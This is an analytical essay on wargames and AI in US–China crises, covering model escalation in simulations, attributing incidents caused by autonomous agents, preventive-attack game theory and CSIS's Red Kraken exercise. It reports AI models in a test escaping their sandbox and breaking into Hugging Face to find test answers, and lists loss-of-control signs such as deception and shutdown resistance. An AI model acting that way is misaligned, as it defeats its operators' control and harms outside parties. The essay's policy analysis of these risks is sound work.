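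This is a good reason not to treat Payne's percentages as real-world probabilities, but a weaker reason to disregard the results when considering language models as advisers. A president may never ask a language model whether to launch, but an aide might use one to summarise intelligence or draft the list of options. Payne's models never chose a concession, and if a model also left concessions off the list, a president could easily overlook them.

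### Where the escalation comes from

If models do escalate too readily, Panda and Reddie suspect the cause is their training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence requires it, while officials share their doubts only in private meetings. Those doubts are therefore missing from the public record used to train models.

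In September 2026, Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offered another explanation in War on the Rocks. They had AI players act as two nuclear states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again when Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, this time without any demonstrations. But when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

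They conclude that the game's objectives, rather than the model, may produce the escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and they admit at least two differences from Payne's setup: their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and had no assigned goal in the first two versions.

The other studies suggest that both explanations are partly right. GPT-5.2 went from passive to ruthless without any retraining, so the situation in the game clearly matters. GPT-4 was cautious at George Mason even though its training data presumably included the same strategic classics. But when Jensen and colleagues put identical questions to seven models, the answers differed significantly, and the design of the questions cannot explain those differences. Training seems to give each model different tendencies, which the game brings out or suppresses.

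### Human players or many runs

League and Dawson also want to change how researchers use wargames. They find that most analytic wargames have too few runs and control games, a problem that is very hard to fix with human players, who have different backgrounds and play differently from day to day. AI players can start with identical instructions and complete hundreds of games in a few hours.

Their first proposed experiment would run one fixed version of a model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether the players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a menu. With 400 runs, half of them with an assigned goal, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift in nuclear use from 50 to about 64 per cent. A comparison among Hoover's 48 human teams could reliably detect only shifts of about 35 percentage points or more.

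Panda and Reddie object that games between language models, however precise, provide data only about language models. They argue that wargame data are valuable because they are about people, including what the players know from their careers, how much risk they accept and how they influence each other. They therefore call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargaming in this sense. They would rather use AI to draft scenarios, help human players think through a rival's responses and search the notes for patterns afterwards.

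League and Dawson agree with Panda and Reddie that AI-only games reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight. They also concede that repeating a game cannot remove a model's bias, and compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In some Napoleonic games they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, as if the model were reproducing the historical record. They disagree with Panda and Reddie mainly about whether machine decisions deserve study in their own right. League and Dawson think they do, because people and AI may soon make strategic decisions together.

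Panda and Reddie are right about the central uncertainty in a crisis between Washington and Beijing. No number of runs can establish how Chinese leaders would respond to the deaths of fishermen. An AI agent played Beijing in a July 2026 exercise, but although it doesn't tire, it is no substitute for a Chinese opponent. League and Dawson are right that a government should know an AI adviser's habits before relying on it, and data about the model are the right evidence for that.

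Neither kind of study shows what happens when people receive the advice. Officials might ignore an aggressive recommendation, or they might trust it because it is confidently worded. Jaffer and Jones suggest an experiment in which two human councils play each other and only one has an AI assistant. Repeating it with enough councils, and adding games in which neither side has an assistant, would test fairly directly whether AI advice makes leaders more likely to escalate.

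## Incidents that could not be attributed, 2025

In the Hoover games, everyone knew that an American destroyer had fired on the fishing boats, but not why. In the spring of 2025, two organisations gave players the harder problem of choosing a policy towards China without knowing whether China had done anything. The Institute for Security and Technology ran its exercise at a symposium in Washington, and RAND ran its own exercise with four different groups.

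Wargames involved uncertainty about the attacker long before 2025. *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a RAND crisis game in which American computer systems failed while Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. The game showed how hard it is to tell an attack from an accident, a system failure or a hacker's prank. The 2025 exercises added the possibility that an AI system had acted on nobody's orders. Unlike an ordinary software fault, an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself) can choose targets and adapt when defenders respond, so an accident involving one may look like a deliberate attack.

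### Whose system, who used it and who gave the order

Attributing an incident means answering at least three questions, which *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates: which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. An answer to one does not settle the others. For example, *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, an American company's programming agent, to spy on about thirty targets. Even firm proof of the users' identities would not reveal which official, if any, had approved the operation.

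*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how there may be nobody to hold legally responsible when an AI agent commits a crime on nobody's orders. The agent is not a legal person, its developer did not foresee the crime, and its user did not intend it. Investigators also have difficulty telling an attack that nobody ordered from one whose orders were well hidden, because in both cases nobody claims the attack or makes a demand.

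The evidence is also split between the victim and the company hosting the agent's underlying model. Chocron and colleagues explain that the victim sees what the agent does, while the host has logs linking the agent's requests to a customer's account. Neither can connect the agent's actions to the account on its own. The 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face was attributed only when the victim's investigation converged with OpenAI's.

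Under one proposal, an authorised investigator would plant a distinctive phrase, or an unusual combination of details, where the agent will read it. The investigator would then ask the company hosting the model to search a short period of its logs for that phrase or combination. This could identify the owners of many runaway or criminal agents, but only if the model runs on the hosting company's computers and the company is honest. An intelligence service could avoid detection by this method by running a model on its own machines, and a Chinese company might need Beijing's permission to answer an American request. A failed search would therefore be weak evidence that China was not responsible.

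AI may help investigators as well as attackers, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open which side gains more. Attackers who share tools are harder to tell apart, can frame one another more easily, and leave fewer human traces. But AI can also sift evidence faster, and an attacker's custom-built system may behave in recognisable ways. Even an attribution method that works may be too slow for a president who has to respond within days.

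### The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology held a crisis simulation alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most advanced AI. Loss of control means that an AI system goes beyond its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results.

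Infrastructure weaknesses and signs of foreign interference then appeared, along with hints that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at every intellectual task. These clues made the incident more alarming but did little to clarify its cause. The laboratory's model could behave in the same strange way whether a foreign intruder had tampered with it or it had gone wrong by itself. The interference might also be a separate operation by a government that had noticed the laboratory was in trouble.

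Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. They argued about how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the system and what the law allowed. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such contingencies, and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all.

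The institute does not report how many people took part or what each team decided, and it lists no recommendations from the players. It concludes that existing crisis-response models may be unable to cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats, and that oversight, decision-making and coordination have to improve. This is plausible but very general. The teams' decisions would have been especially useful because somebody played China. RAND's players discussed asking Beijing for help, and a China team could have shown how the Chinese government might see such a request.

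The exercise influenced the institute's later work. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) write in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that two of the institute's tabletop exercises revealed a gap in knowledge and perception about the consequences of losing control of AI. They propose that governments watch for seven indicators, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and rate the danger from level 0 to level 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. At level 5, the means of control have failed and few ways remain to contain the harm.

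A government that kept such a record would have some idea, before a crisis, of how plausible a cause an uncontrolled AI would be. But the levels describe how far a system is outside human control, not whose system it is. American officials would also know much less about Chinese laboratories than about their own, which could bias them towards seeing an American incident as an accident and a Chinese one as an attack.

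### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account. It summarises four two-hour sessions of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", run over two months from the spring of 2025. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president, and a facilitator chaired each session as national security adviser.

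The first turn opened with a huge cyberattack on the United States. It struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that run water and power supplies, and 26 people died in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, but nobody knew who was behind them. The players discussed likely culprits, considered options from their staffs and recommended a response.

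The second turn was set a week later. The players now learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. Nobody controlled the agents, which had no known motive and did not communicate. They had spread through computer systems worldwide and taken over factories, among other things. The players reviewed their earlier advice and recommended new steps.

The four groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The last group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts. Despite these differences, all four groups spent part of the first turn considering whether China was involved.

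Their answers mattered because each pointed to a different policy towards Beijing:

- **China.** Players considered an attack by China an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** Players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **An AI acting by itself.** Players wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

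In the players' view, the first policy ruled out the third, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation against a runaway AI. Players who had the same facts but suspected different culprits therefore favoured incompatible responses before anyone knew the cause. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected each culprit or what each group finally recommended, so the result does not show that one group attacked China while another asked for its help.

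Even after learning that AI agents were responsible, players still wanted a way to trace the agents' origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, China would be best placed to explain the software, and its engineers' knowledge could save lives, but Beijing would have a strong reason to deny the connection.

### What each mistake would cost

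The table below compares three responses to the first turn. The scores are invented. Each is the extra damage compared with the best response to that cause, so the best response scores 0. The row for waiting assumes Washington learns the cause after a week and then responds correctly.

| Response | China ordered the attack | A terrorist or criminal group did it | An AI acted on nobody's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
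| Retaliate against China | Right choice: 0 | A conflict with an innocent country, while the group remains free: 80 | A conflict with a country whose help is urgent, while the agents spread: 100 |
| Ask China for help | The attacker learns what investigators know and gains time: 60 | Right choice: 0 | Right choice: 0 |
| Wait a week | China can strike again or move against Taiwan: 20 | The group can hide or strike again: 10 | The agents reach many more systems: 40 |

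Suppose that officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that China ordered the attack, and a 25 per cent chance of each other cause. The expected cost of each response is its three scores weighted by those chances:

- Retaliate: (0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 80) + (0.25 × 100) = 45
- Ask for help: (0.5 × 60) + (0.25 × 0) + (0.25 × 0) = 30
- Wait: (0.5 × 20) + (0.25 × 10) + (0.25 × 40) = 22.5

Retaliation scores worst even though China is the most likely culprit. If the other two causes stay equally likely, asking for help is best when the chance that China did it is below about 38 per cent, waiting is best between about 38 and 76 per cent, and retaliation is best only above that. Different scores would move these limits, but as long as attacking the wrong country is the worst mistake, believing that China is probably responsible is a poor reason to retaliate.

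The case for waiting is fragile. If the agents spread twice as fast, so that a week's delay costs 80 instead of 40, the expected cost of waiting rises to 32.5 and asking for help becomes the better choice. Waiting also depends on investigators finding the answer. If they fail, Washington has paid for the delay and still faces the original choice, with asking for help costing another 30. At 50 per cent suspicion, waiting then beats asking immediately only if investigators have more than a 75 per cent chance of success:

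22.5 + 30 × (chance of failure) < 30

The chance of failure must therefore be below 25 per cent. This supports the players' demand for faster attribution, one of the main results of the RAND sessions. A faster investigation reduces what players lose by waiting, and a more reliable one makes waiting more likely to help.

An early US decision is hard to reverse because China responds to it. Suppose the United States sends extra forces towards Taiwan, China sends ships to meet them, and a week later Washington discovers that nobody ordered the cyberattack. It can turn its ships around, but Chinese commanders have already watched it prepare for war over something they did not do. If it then asks them to share data from their networks, they may suspect that it is looking for targets. A president who has publicly blamed China would also have to admit the mistake at home before asking Beijing for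 help.

Asking for help is easier to undo. Washington can end the conversation if it finds China was guilty, but it cannot take back what it has revealed about the damage or the investigation. It could reveal little at first by asking only whether Chinese systems were also under attack. A convincing yes would make Chinese responsibility less likely but would not rule it out, since malicious software can spread back to the country that released it.

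Some defensive steps make sense whatever the cause. RAND's players suggested better protecting essential infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These measures don't require Washington to accuse anyone, and they can reduce the harm from waiting.

### Whether uncertainty makes leaders more cautious

A government that cannot identify its attacker may have nobody to retaliate against. Molander and colleagues expected militaries to respond very cautiously because attacks would be hard to recognise. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* similarly suggests that attackers who are less likely to be identified may run a lower risk of escalation.

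The RAND sessions show why this caution might not last. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. In the first turn they also did not know who had attacked, which gave them a reason to hold back even though uncertainty about what would come next gave them a reason to act at once.

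They also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the chaos, and asked for ways to deter it. Such deterrence could cause inadvertent escalation, because an American show of force meant to keep China out of the crisis might look to Beijing like the start of retaliation for a cyberattack that China had not carried out. Washington could explain its intent if the two governments were talking.

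### A back channel to Beijing

Players in all four sessions thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a runaway AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on this danger before any crisis, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the problem. They also asked for ready-made plans for diplomatic cooperation, because a week is very little time to arrange it. In one session, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments would need a secure way to talk without the affected networks.

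The proposal mostly addresses the second turn, when the players already know that nobody controls the agents. By then the two governments face a common threat, and the main obstacles are practical. In the first turn, a channel would matter more but be harder to use, because the official at the other end might be working for the attacker. A Chinese denial would be weak evidence by itself, but it would help more if the two sides had agreed beforehand what evidence to exchange, such as captured copies of the agents or the times when each country's systems failed.

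Nobody represented China in the RAND sessions, so the players never found out whether Beijing would answer, or what it would want in return.

### The objection that the organisers built in the ambiguity

RAND's organisers withheld the culprit's identity and then asked the players how to respond to the uncertainty. Unsurprisingly, the players wanted better attribution. They would presumably have asked for better information about whatever the organisers had hidden.

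The choice of crisis also affects how hard the cause is to identify. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), the interviewer says loss of control is unlikely to happen overnight, with a hostile takeover of cyberspace and a dramatic blackout. That scenario is fairly close to RAND's script. Mariami Tkeshelashvili expects human oversight to erode gradually, with warning signs that people dismiss as glitches. If she is right, investigators in a real crisis might have earlier incidents to compare with the attack, and might find its cause easier to identify than RAND's players did.

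Girven, a member of RAND's team, gives the usual reply when he writes that the goal "is not prediction but preparedness". An exercise can reveal that officials have no agreed way of deciding how much evidence justifies retaliation, even if the particular attack never happens. The organisers created the ambiguity by hiding the culprit, but they had less to do with the responses being incompatible. The players worked out that mobilising against China would wreck any cooperation with it. The organisers did supply some of the options through the players' fictional staffs, so this finding still depends partly on them.

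The reply has a limit, because a fire drill tests an evacuation plan and RAND's players had no plan to test. They could say what they wished they had, but not find out whether it would help. Smith and colleagues plan later sessions in which players may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or may receive a prepared plan to criticise. Randomly giving half the groups an attribution tool, much as Hoover randomised its weapon's accuracy, would require many more than four groups, but the series has reached a suitable size. Girven counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios, and *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten sessions with 119 participants for a single scenario about an AI-generated virus.

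The tool should sometimes be wrong. In the existing script, every group learns the truth after a week, which makes waiting look safer than it would be for real officials. A more demanding version would give players an estimate, say a 70 per cent chance that China was responsible, and never confirm it. They would have to decide how much certainty they needed before using force, and whether to tell Beijing that they suspected it.

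## Exercises on AI-enabled cyberattack and preventive attack, 2026

The players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" faced a cyberattack that nobody had ordered. By 2026, researchers were also using games to study whether the United States or China might deliberately attack the other's AI industry to slow it down. Strategists call this a preventive attack, in which a government strikes because it expects to be weaker later, even though its rival is not about to strike. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game on this subject.

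In Breakwater, the United States and China are racing towards AGI. Either might attack to secure its lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first, using military force, cyber operations or other means beyond normal peacetime statecraft. RAND wants to know under what conditions a competitor would attack, how beliefs about the pace of AI progress change the risks leaders will take, and what makes the race more or less stable.

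RAND presents the results of the first plays only as "initial observations and hypotheses", so the game cannot yet show how likely a preventive attack is. The game's subject may also influence the players, who will probably consider such an attack sooner than a real cabinet would.

### When an attack would look worthwhile

A rough calculation shows why beliefs about AGI matter so much. The expected benefit of a preventive attack is:

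chance that the rival gets AGI first × harm if it does × chance that the attack prevents it

Suppose Beijing thinks the United States has a 50 per cent chance of getting AGI first, estimates that this would do China 100 units of harm, and gives sabotage a 40 per cent chance of preventing it. The expected benefit of sabotage is 0.5 × 100 × 0.4 = 20, so the attack looks worthwhile if Beijing expects American retaliation to do 10 units of harm. But if Beijing expects to catch up within two years, it might estimate the harm from an American lead at only 20, which reduces the benefit to 4. These numbers are invented, and no government knows the real values.

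*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of variables that affect the risk of such an attack. According to a RAND paper with almost the same title, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first.

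*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) as science fiction while it remains theoretical. It adds that an attack might not eliminate the rival's AI programme, and that both countries have nuclear weapons. The first of these reasons not to attack is not very comforting, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence may also underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

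Import AI describes a similar dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Officials need to know how powerful AI might become, but telling them could make a preventive attack more likely. Wargames may have the same effect if the organisers tell senior officials that a Chinese breakthrough would be decisive, because that belief makes an attack attractive.

Several proposals for avoiding an attack address different parts of Beijing's calculation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. If spare data centres reduced the chance of successful sabotage from 40 to 10 per cent, Beijing's expected benefit would fall from 20 to 5, less than what it would lose from retaliation.

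*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how Washington could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI against them. Rivals would not need complete reassurance. In the example, reducing the expected harm from 100 to 40 is enough, because the benefit of attacking is then only 8. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines the two approaches and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

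Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. In their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. The scheme is hard to combine with Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, because neither country could credibly threaten to disable data centres that the other had made resilient. It also requires governments to recognise a bid for dominance, which may look the same as a company training a much larger model to win more customers.

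### A truce that may run out of time

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is a mathematical model with no human players. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, suppose each country scores 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage each other. If only one sabotages, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each country scores more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and score 1 instead of 3.

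RAND then adds powerful new weapons, repeated dealings between the two countries and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated dealings is surprising, because they often help people cooperate by making cheaters expect punishment later.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which uses a different model, offers a possible explanation. The nearer AGI seems, the less time remains to punish a cheater. In the paper's example, a country that breaks a truce gets 5 points instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 2. In every later round, both sides sabotage each other and it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. The truce can therefore hold only if the two countries expect at least one more round on average. If there is a one-in-four chance that AGI ends the race after each round, they can expect three more rounds and keeping the truce is the better choice, but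 if the chance is two in three, they can expect only half a round and are better off cheating.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude more hopefully that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If a country that raced ahead alone ran a serious risk of losing control of its own AI, its payoff might be 2 instead of 5, and neither side would gain by breaking the truce. RAND agrees that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but finds that a state cheating solely to get AGI first will be deterred only if others can detect the cheating.

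### Players who wanted to strike first

These models cannot establish what payoffs real officials have in mind, but RAND's "Cyber Surprise" games, played in six sessions in 2025, provide some evidence about Americans. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, the players had the same roles as in "Robot Insurgency". They learned that China had built an AI system called LING MAO that could write code, analyse it and repair weaknesses in it. As the system came online, American spies began to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks.

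Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffered crippling disruptions just before a typhoon. The evidence pointed towards Beijing but wasn't conclusive. Many players nevertheless argued for sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and several described the choice as "use it or lose it". Others raised the possibility of stealing the model.

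The players first noticed that China had repaired its own networks. The repairs were defensive, but they took away American options, which created pressure to act quickly. Beijing could have caused this alarm without intending any attack, which would be inadvertent escalation. The players also lacked reliable intelligence about LING MAO and the progress of comparable American models, so they could not tell whether they were falling behind.

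The scenario doesn't show whether the repairs alone would lead players to recommend sabotage, because the cyberattacks followed within days. RAND could test this by running some sessions without the attacks. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* includes "Cyber Surprise" in a synthesis of 26 games about losing control of AI. That classification is reasonable, since LING MAO might have been acting without orders. But it makes the players' interest in sabotage more worrying, because attacking the system could remove the operators' last means of controlling it.

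Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's usual procedures. This fits the RAND paper's argument about when attacks are most likely. But nobody assigned these beliefs at random, so those players may have been more hawkish to begin with.

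RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI safety and lost jobs. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond. This ambiguity would help a government that wants to slow a rival's AI industry without provoking retaliation.

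### Members of Congress against an AI agent

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a tabletop exercise in which an attacker targeted the networks an army relies on to move. The players came from the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on competition with China. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* names five of them: the Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul, and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández. Congressional staff also took part. The organisers sent reporters out before play began so everyone could speak more freely.

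CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a wargame set in the summer of 2027. China holds its largest exercise yet around Taiwan and effectively quarantines the island, while American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on US transport networks. Beijing wants to delay the deployment of American forces and put the president under political pressure at home. An AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. CSIS trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

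Each side distributed a limited number of tokens across ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned AI and the data it uses, and included stolen credentials, misinformation, false sensor readings and prompt injection (tricking an AI system into following an attacker's instructions). A side won a target by placing three more tokens there than its opponent.

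| Move | American defence | Red Kraken's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread between traditional infrastructure and AI systems | West Coast ports, with disruption lasting about three to five days |
| 2 | Major transport hubs, leaving important commercial services exposed | Ports again, and the software and IT services that connect shippers, carriers, terminals and the government |
| 3 | Still spread across many targets | Undefended AI-enabled logistics software and the data used to schedule cargo |

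By the third move, the agent had switched from stopping traffic to corrupting the information used to direct it. This could be harder to notice than a closed port, because shipments would keep moving, some of them to the wrong place. CSIS concludes that Beijing could slow an American mobilisation in this way without making its intentions clear.

Defense One reports that the players also had to decide how closely to work with private companies and whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. CSIS reports where the players put their tokens but not how they judged the effect of moving forces, so the exercise provides little evidence about escalation.

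The scenario does suggest one way escalation could happen. American officials believe that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon has spent years breaking into US infrastructure to be able to disrupt it in a conflict. If American defenders began searching port networks thoroughly during a Taiwan crisis, China could lose that access within days. It would then have the same reason to act early that RAND's players had when LING MAO repaired China's networks, even if Washington considered the search purely defensive.

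### How much the rules decided

Red Kraken's habit of moving towards weakly defended targets is less clever than it sounds, because the rules made it easy. The exercise resembles a Colonel Blotto game, a standard game theory problem in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. In an invented example, each side has 30 tokens and Washington puts three on each of the ten targets. An attacker who knows this needs six tokens to win a target, so it can win five. To be safe everywhere, Washington would need 28 tokens on every target, or 280 in total. Any competent opponent who can predict the defence will find a gap, whether or not it thinks like a Chinese general.

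CSIS says the exercise demonstrated "how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing". Its evidence is that the attacks resembled those of two Chinese groups, Volt Typhoon and Silk Typhoon. But some resemblance is to be expected from an agent trained on past Chinese operations. A better test would be to train the agent only on operations before a certain date and see whether it could predict later ones. Even then, it would have learned mainly from attacks that somebody discovered, and China's plans for a war over Taiwan may be quite different.

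The tokens also make cyberattacks more reliable than they have been in practice, because a surplus of three decided whether an attack succeeded. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, explains that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within complex secrecy rules and assemble enough experts. He expects AI to give cyberattacks much more strategic value, mainly by easing the shortage of experts. But Beijing would also need to know that the ports would stop working in the right week.

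### What CSIS recommends

CSIS's recommendation to protect logistics software as well as ports and railways follows most directly from the play. In the second and third moves, Red Kraken attacked commercial services and AI-enabled software that the players had left exposed. CSIS wants the government to map the private software and cloud services on which mobilisation depends. It also wants federal contracts to require secure backups, limits on what AI agents may do, and manual procedures in case the software fails. Its proposal for grants to help ports defend themselves also has some basis in the play, since ports were the agent's first target.

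Other recommendations reflect the organisers' wider views. They ask Congress to renew the law on sharing cybersecurity information for the long term and to extend cybersecurity grants for states and cities until 2035, and they want the intelligence agencies to monitor how adversaries adopt AI. The three moves didn't test these proposals, though they may be good ideas. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, also recommends more resilient networks and a shared picture of Chinese hacking. It adds ways to penalise China, an option that doesn't appear in CSIS's account of the play.

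CSIS also recommends more funding for games with AI agents and wants Congress to test draft laws against such agents, with help from think tanks like CSIS. The organisation has an obvious interest in these proposals, and one exercise with one agent is not enough to justify them. Testing a bill against an agent could expose a loophole, but a bill might survive the test only because the agent was weak.

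### A real intrusion and a week's delay

On the day of the exercise, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had broken into another company during a test. According to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), the models were supposed to solve a cybersecurity problem in an isolated environment. Instead they escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers. No one had told them to do this. The damage was limited, and Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and closed the security holes.

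The incident makes it much more plausible that AI agents can attack an outside organisation without anyone's orders, which was one premise of RAND's 2025 games. It was smaller in scale than "Robot Insurgency", with no deaths or power failures. The agents also attacked for a fairly ordinary reason, to cheat on a test, but the victim could hardly have guessed this without knowing that there was a test.

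The delay is a more serious problem for the exercises. CNAS finds that OpenAI apparently did not know what its models had done until about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the attack. The players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" hear of the attack at once, which is reasonable when people have died, and learn its cause a week later. In a real crisis, the cause may not become known in time, and the government may not be the first to learn it.

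If the White House had asked every American AI company during that week whether the agents were theirs, OpenAI could have answered no in good faith. Officials might then have ruled out an American accident and become more suspicious of China. Exercises could give players a sincere but mistaken denial in the first move and reveal the mistake only after they had chosen a response. Some groups of players might never learn the truth because, as CNAS points out, a company is under less pressure to disclose an incident that stays inside its own systems.

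Both companies in the Hugging Face intrusion are based in the United States, so Washington did not have to judge a foreign government's intentions. If the models had instead used stolen passwords to search for their answers in a Chinese AI laboratory's network, the intrusion would have looked to Beijing very much like the sabotage that Breakwater is about. Washington would have wanted to explain that it was an accident, but for the first week it might not have known that an American company was involved.

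Faster reporting by companies could therefore improve safety at home and make a preventive war less likely. CNAS supports mandatory reporting of AI incidents, including those involving models used only inside a company, and a bill introduced in June 2026 would require companies to report significant incidents. RAND counts incident reporting among the domestic controls that make restraint between rivals possible, because a government must know what its own AI industry is doing before it can prove to others that it is holding back.

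## US–China crisis communication on AI, 2024–2026

Once the US government has established that an American AI system caused an incident, an American official still has to tell the Chinese government, and a Chinese official has to take the call. The two presidents have had a hotline since 1998, and the two defence ministries since 2008. But Chinese officials have repeatedly declined to talk when relations were bad, which is when an accident would be most dangerous.

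### Why Beijing may not answer

Thomas Shugart, who wrote the CNAS report on uncrewed forces, explains that Beijing treats contact as a reward for good behaviour, while Washington wants it most when relations are at their worst. Chinese statements support his account. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military meetings and suspended talks on climate change. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

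Chinese officials also doubt that safety measures make China safer. Li Shangfu, then the defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from waters near China. On this view, a hotline makes American patrols less risky and so encourages more of them. The argument has some logic as long as the Americans are the ones who want to call. It is weaker for AI accidents, because the weapon that misfires could be Chinese, as it was in Hoover's Washington game, and Beijing would then need Washington to answer.

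A third reason is suspicion of American motives. In CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), retired Chinese military leaders describe the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as a bad-faith way to avoid international negotiations on autonomous weapons. Asia Times reported that, before the September 2026 summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was getting ahead.

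The standard example is the collision between an American EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese fighter on 1 April 2001. American officials spent about twelve hours trying to reach Chinese officials before a senior Chinese diplomat met the American ambassador. China's leaders depended on their navy's account of what had happened, and no official wanted to speak to the Americans before the leadership had settled on a position. The silence was therefore probably not meant as a message, though an American president could easily interpret it as one in a faster crisis.

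Beijing said the EP-3 had turned into the fighter, and Washington said the fighter had flown too close. After eleven days, the two governments agreed on a letter in which the United States said it was very sorry for the pilot's death and for landing without permission, but did not accept blame for the collision. China then released the 24 crew members. A carefully worded letter might also work after an AI weapon misfires, since Washington could express regret for a software fault without condemning its own sailors. But the EP-3 letter took eleven days to agree on, and the runaway agents in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" would have kept spreading during a delay that long.

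### From Geneva to Beijing

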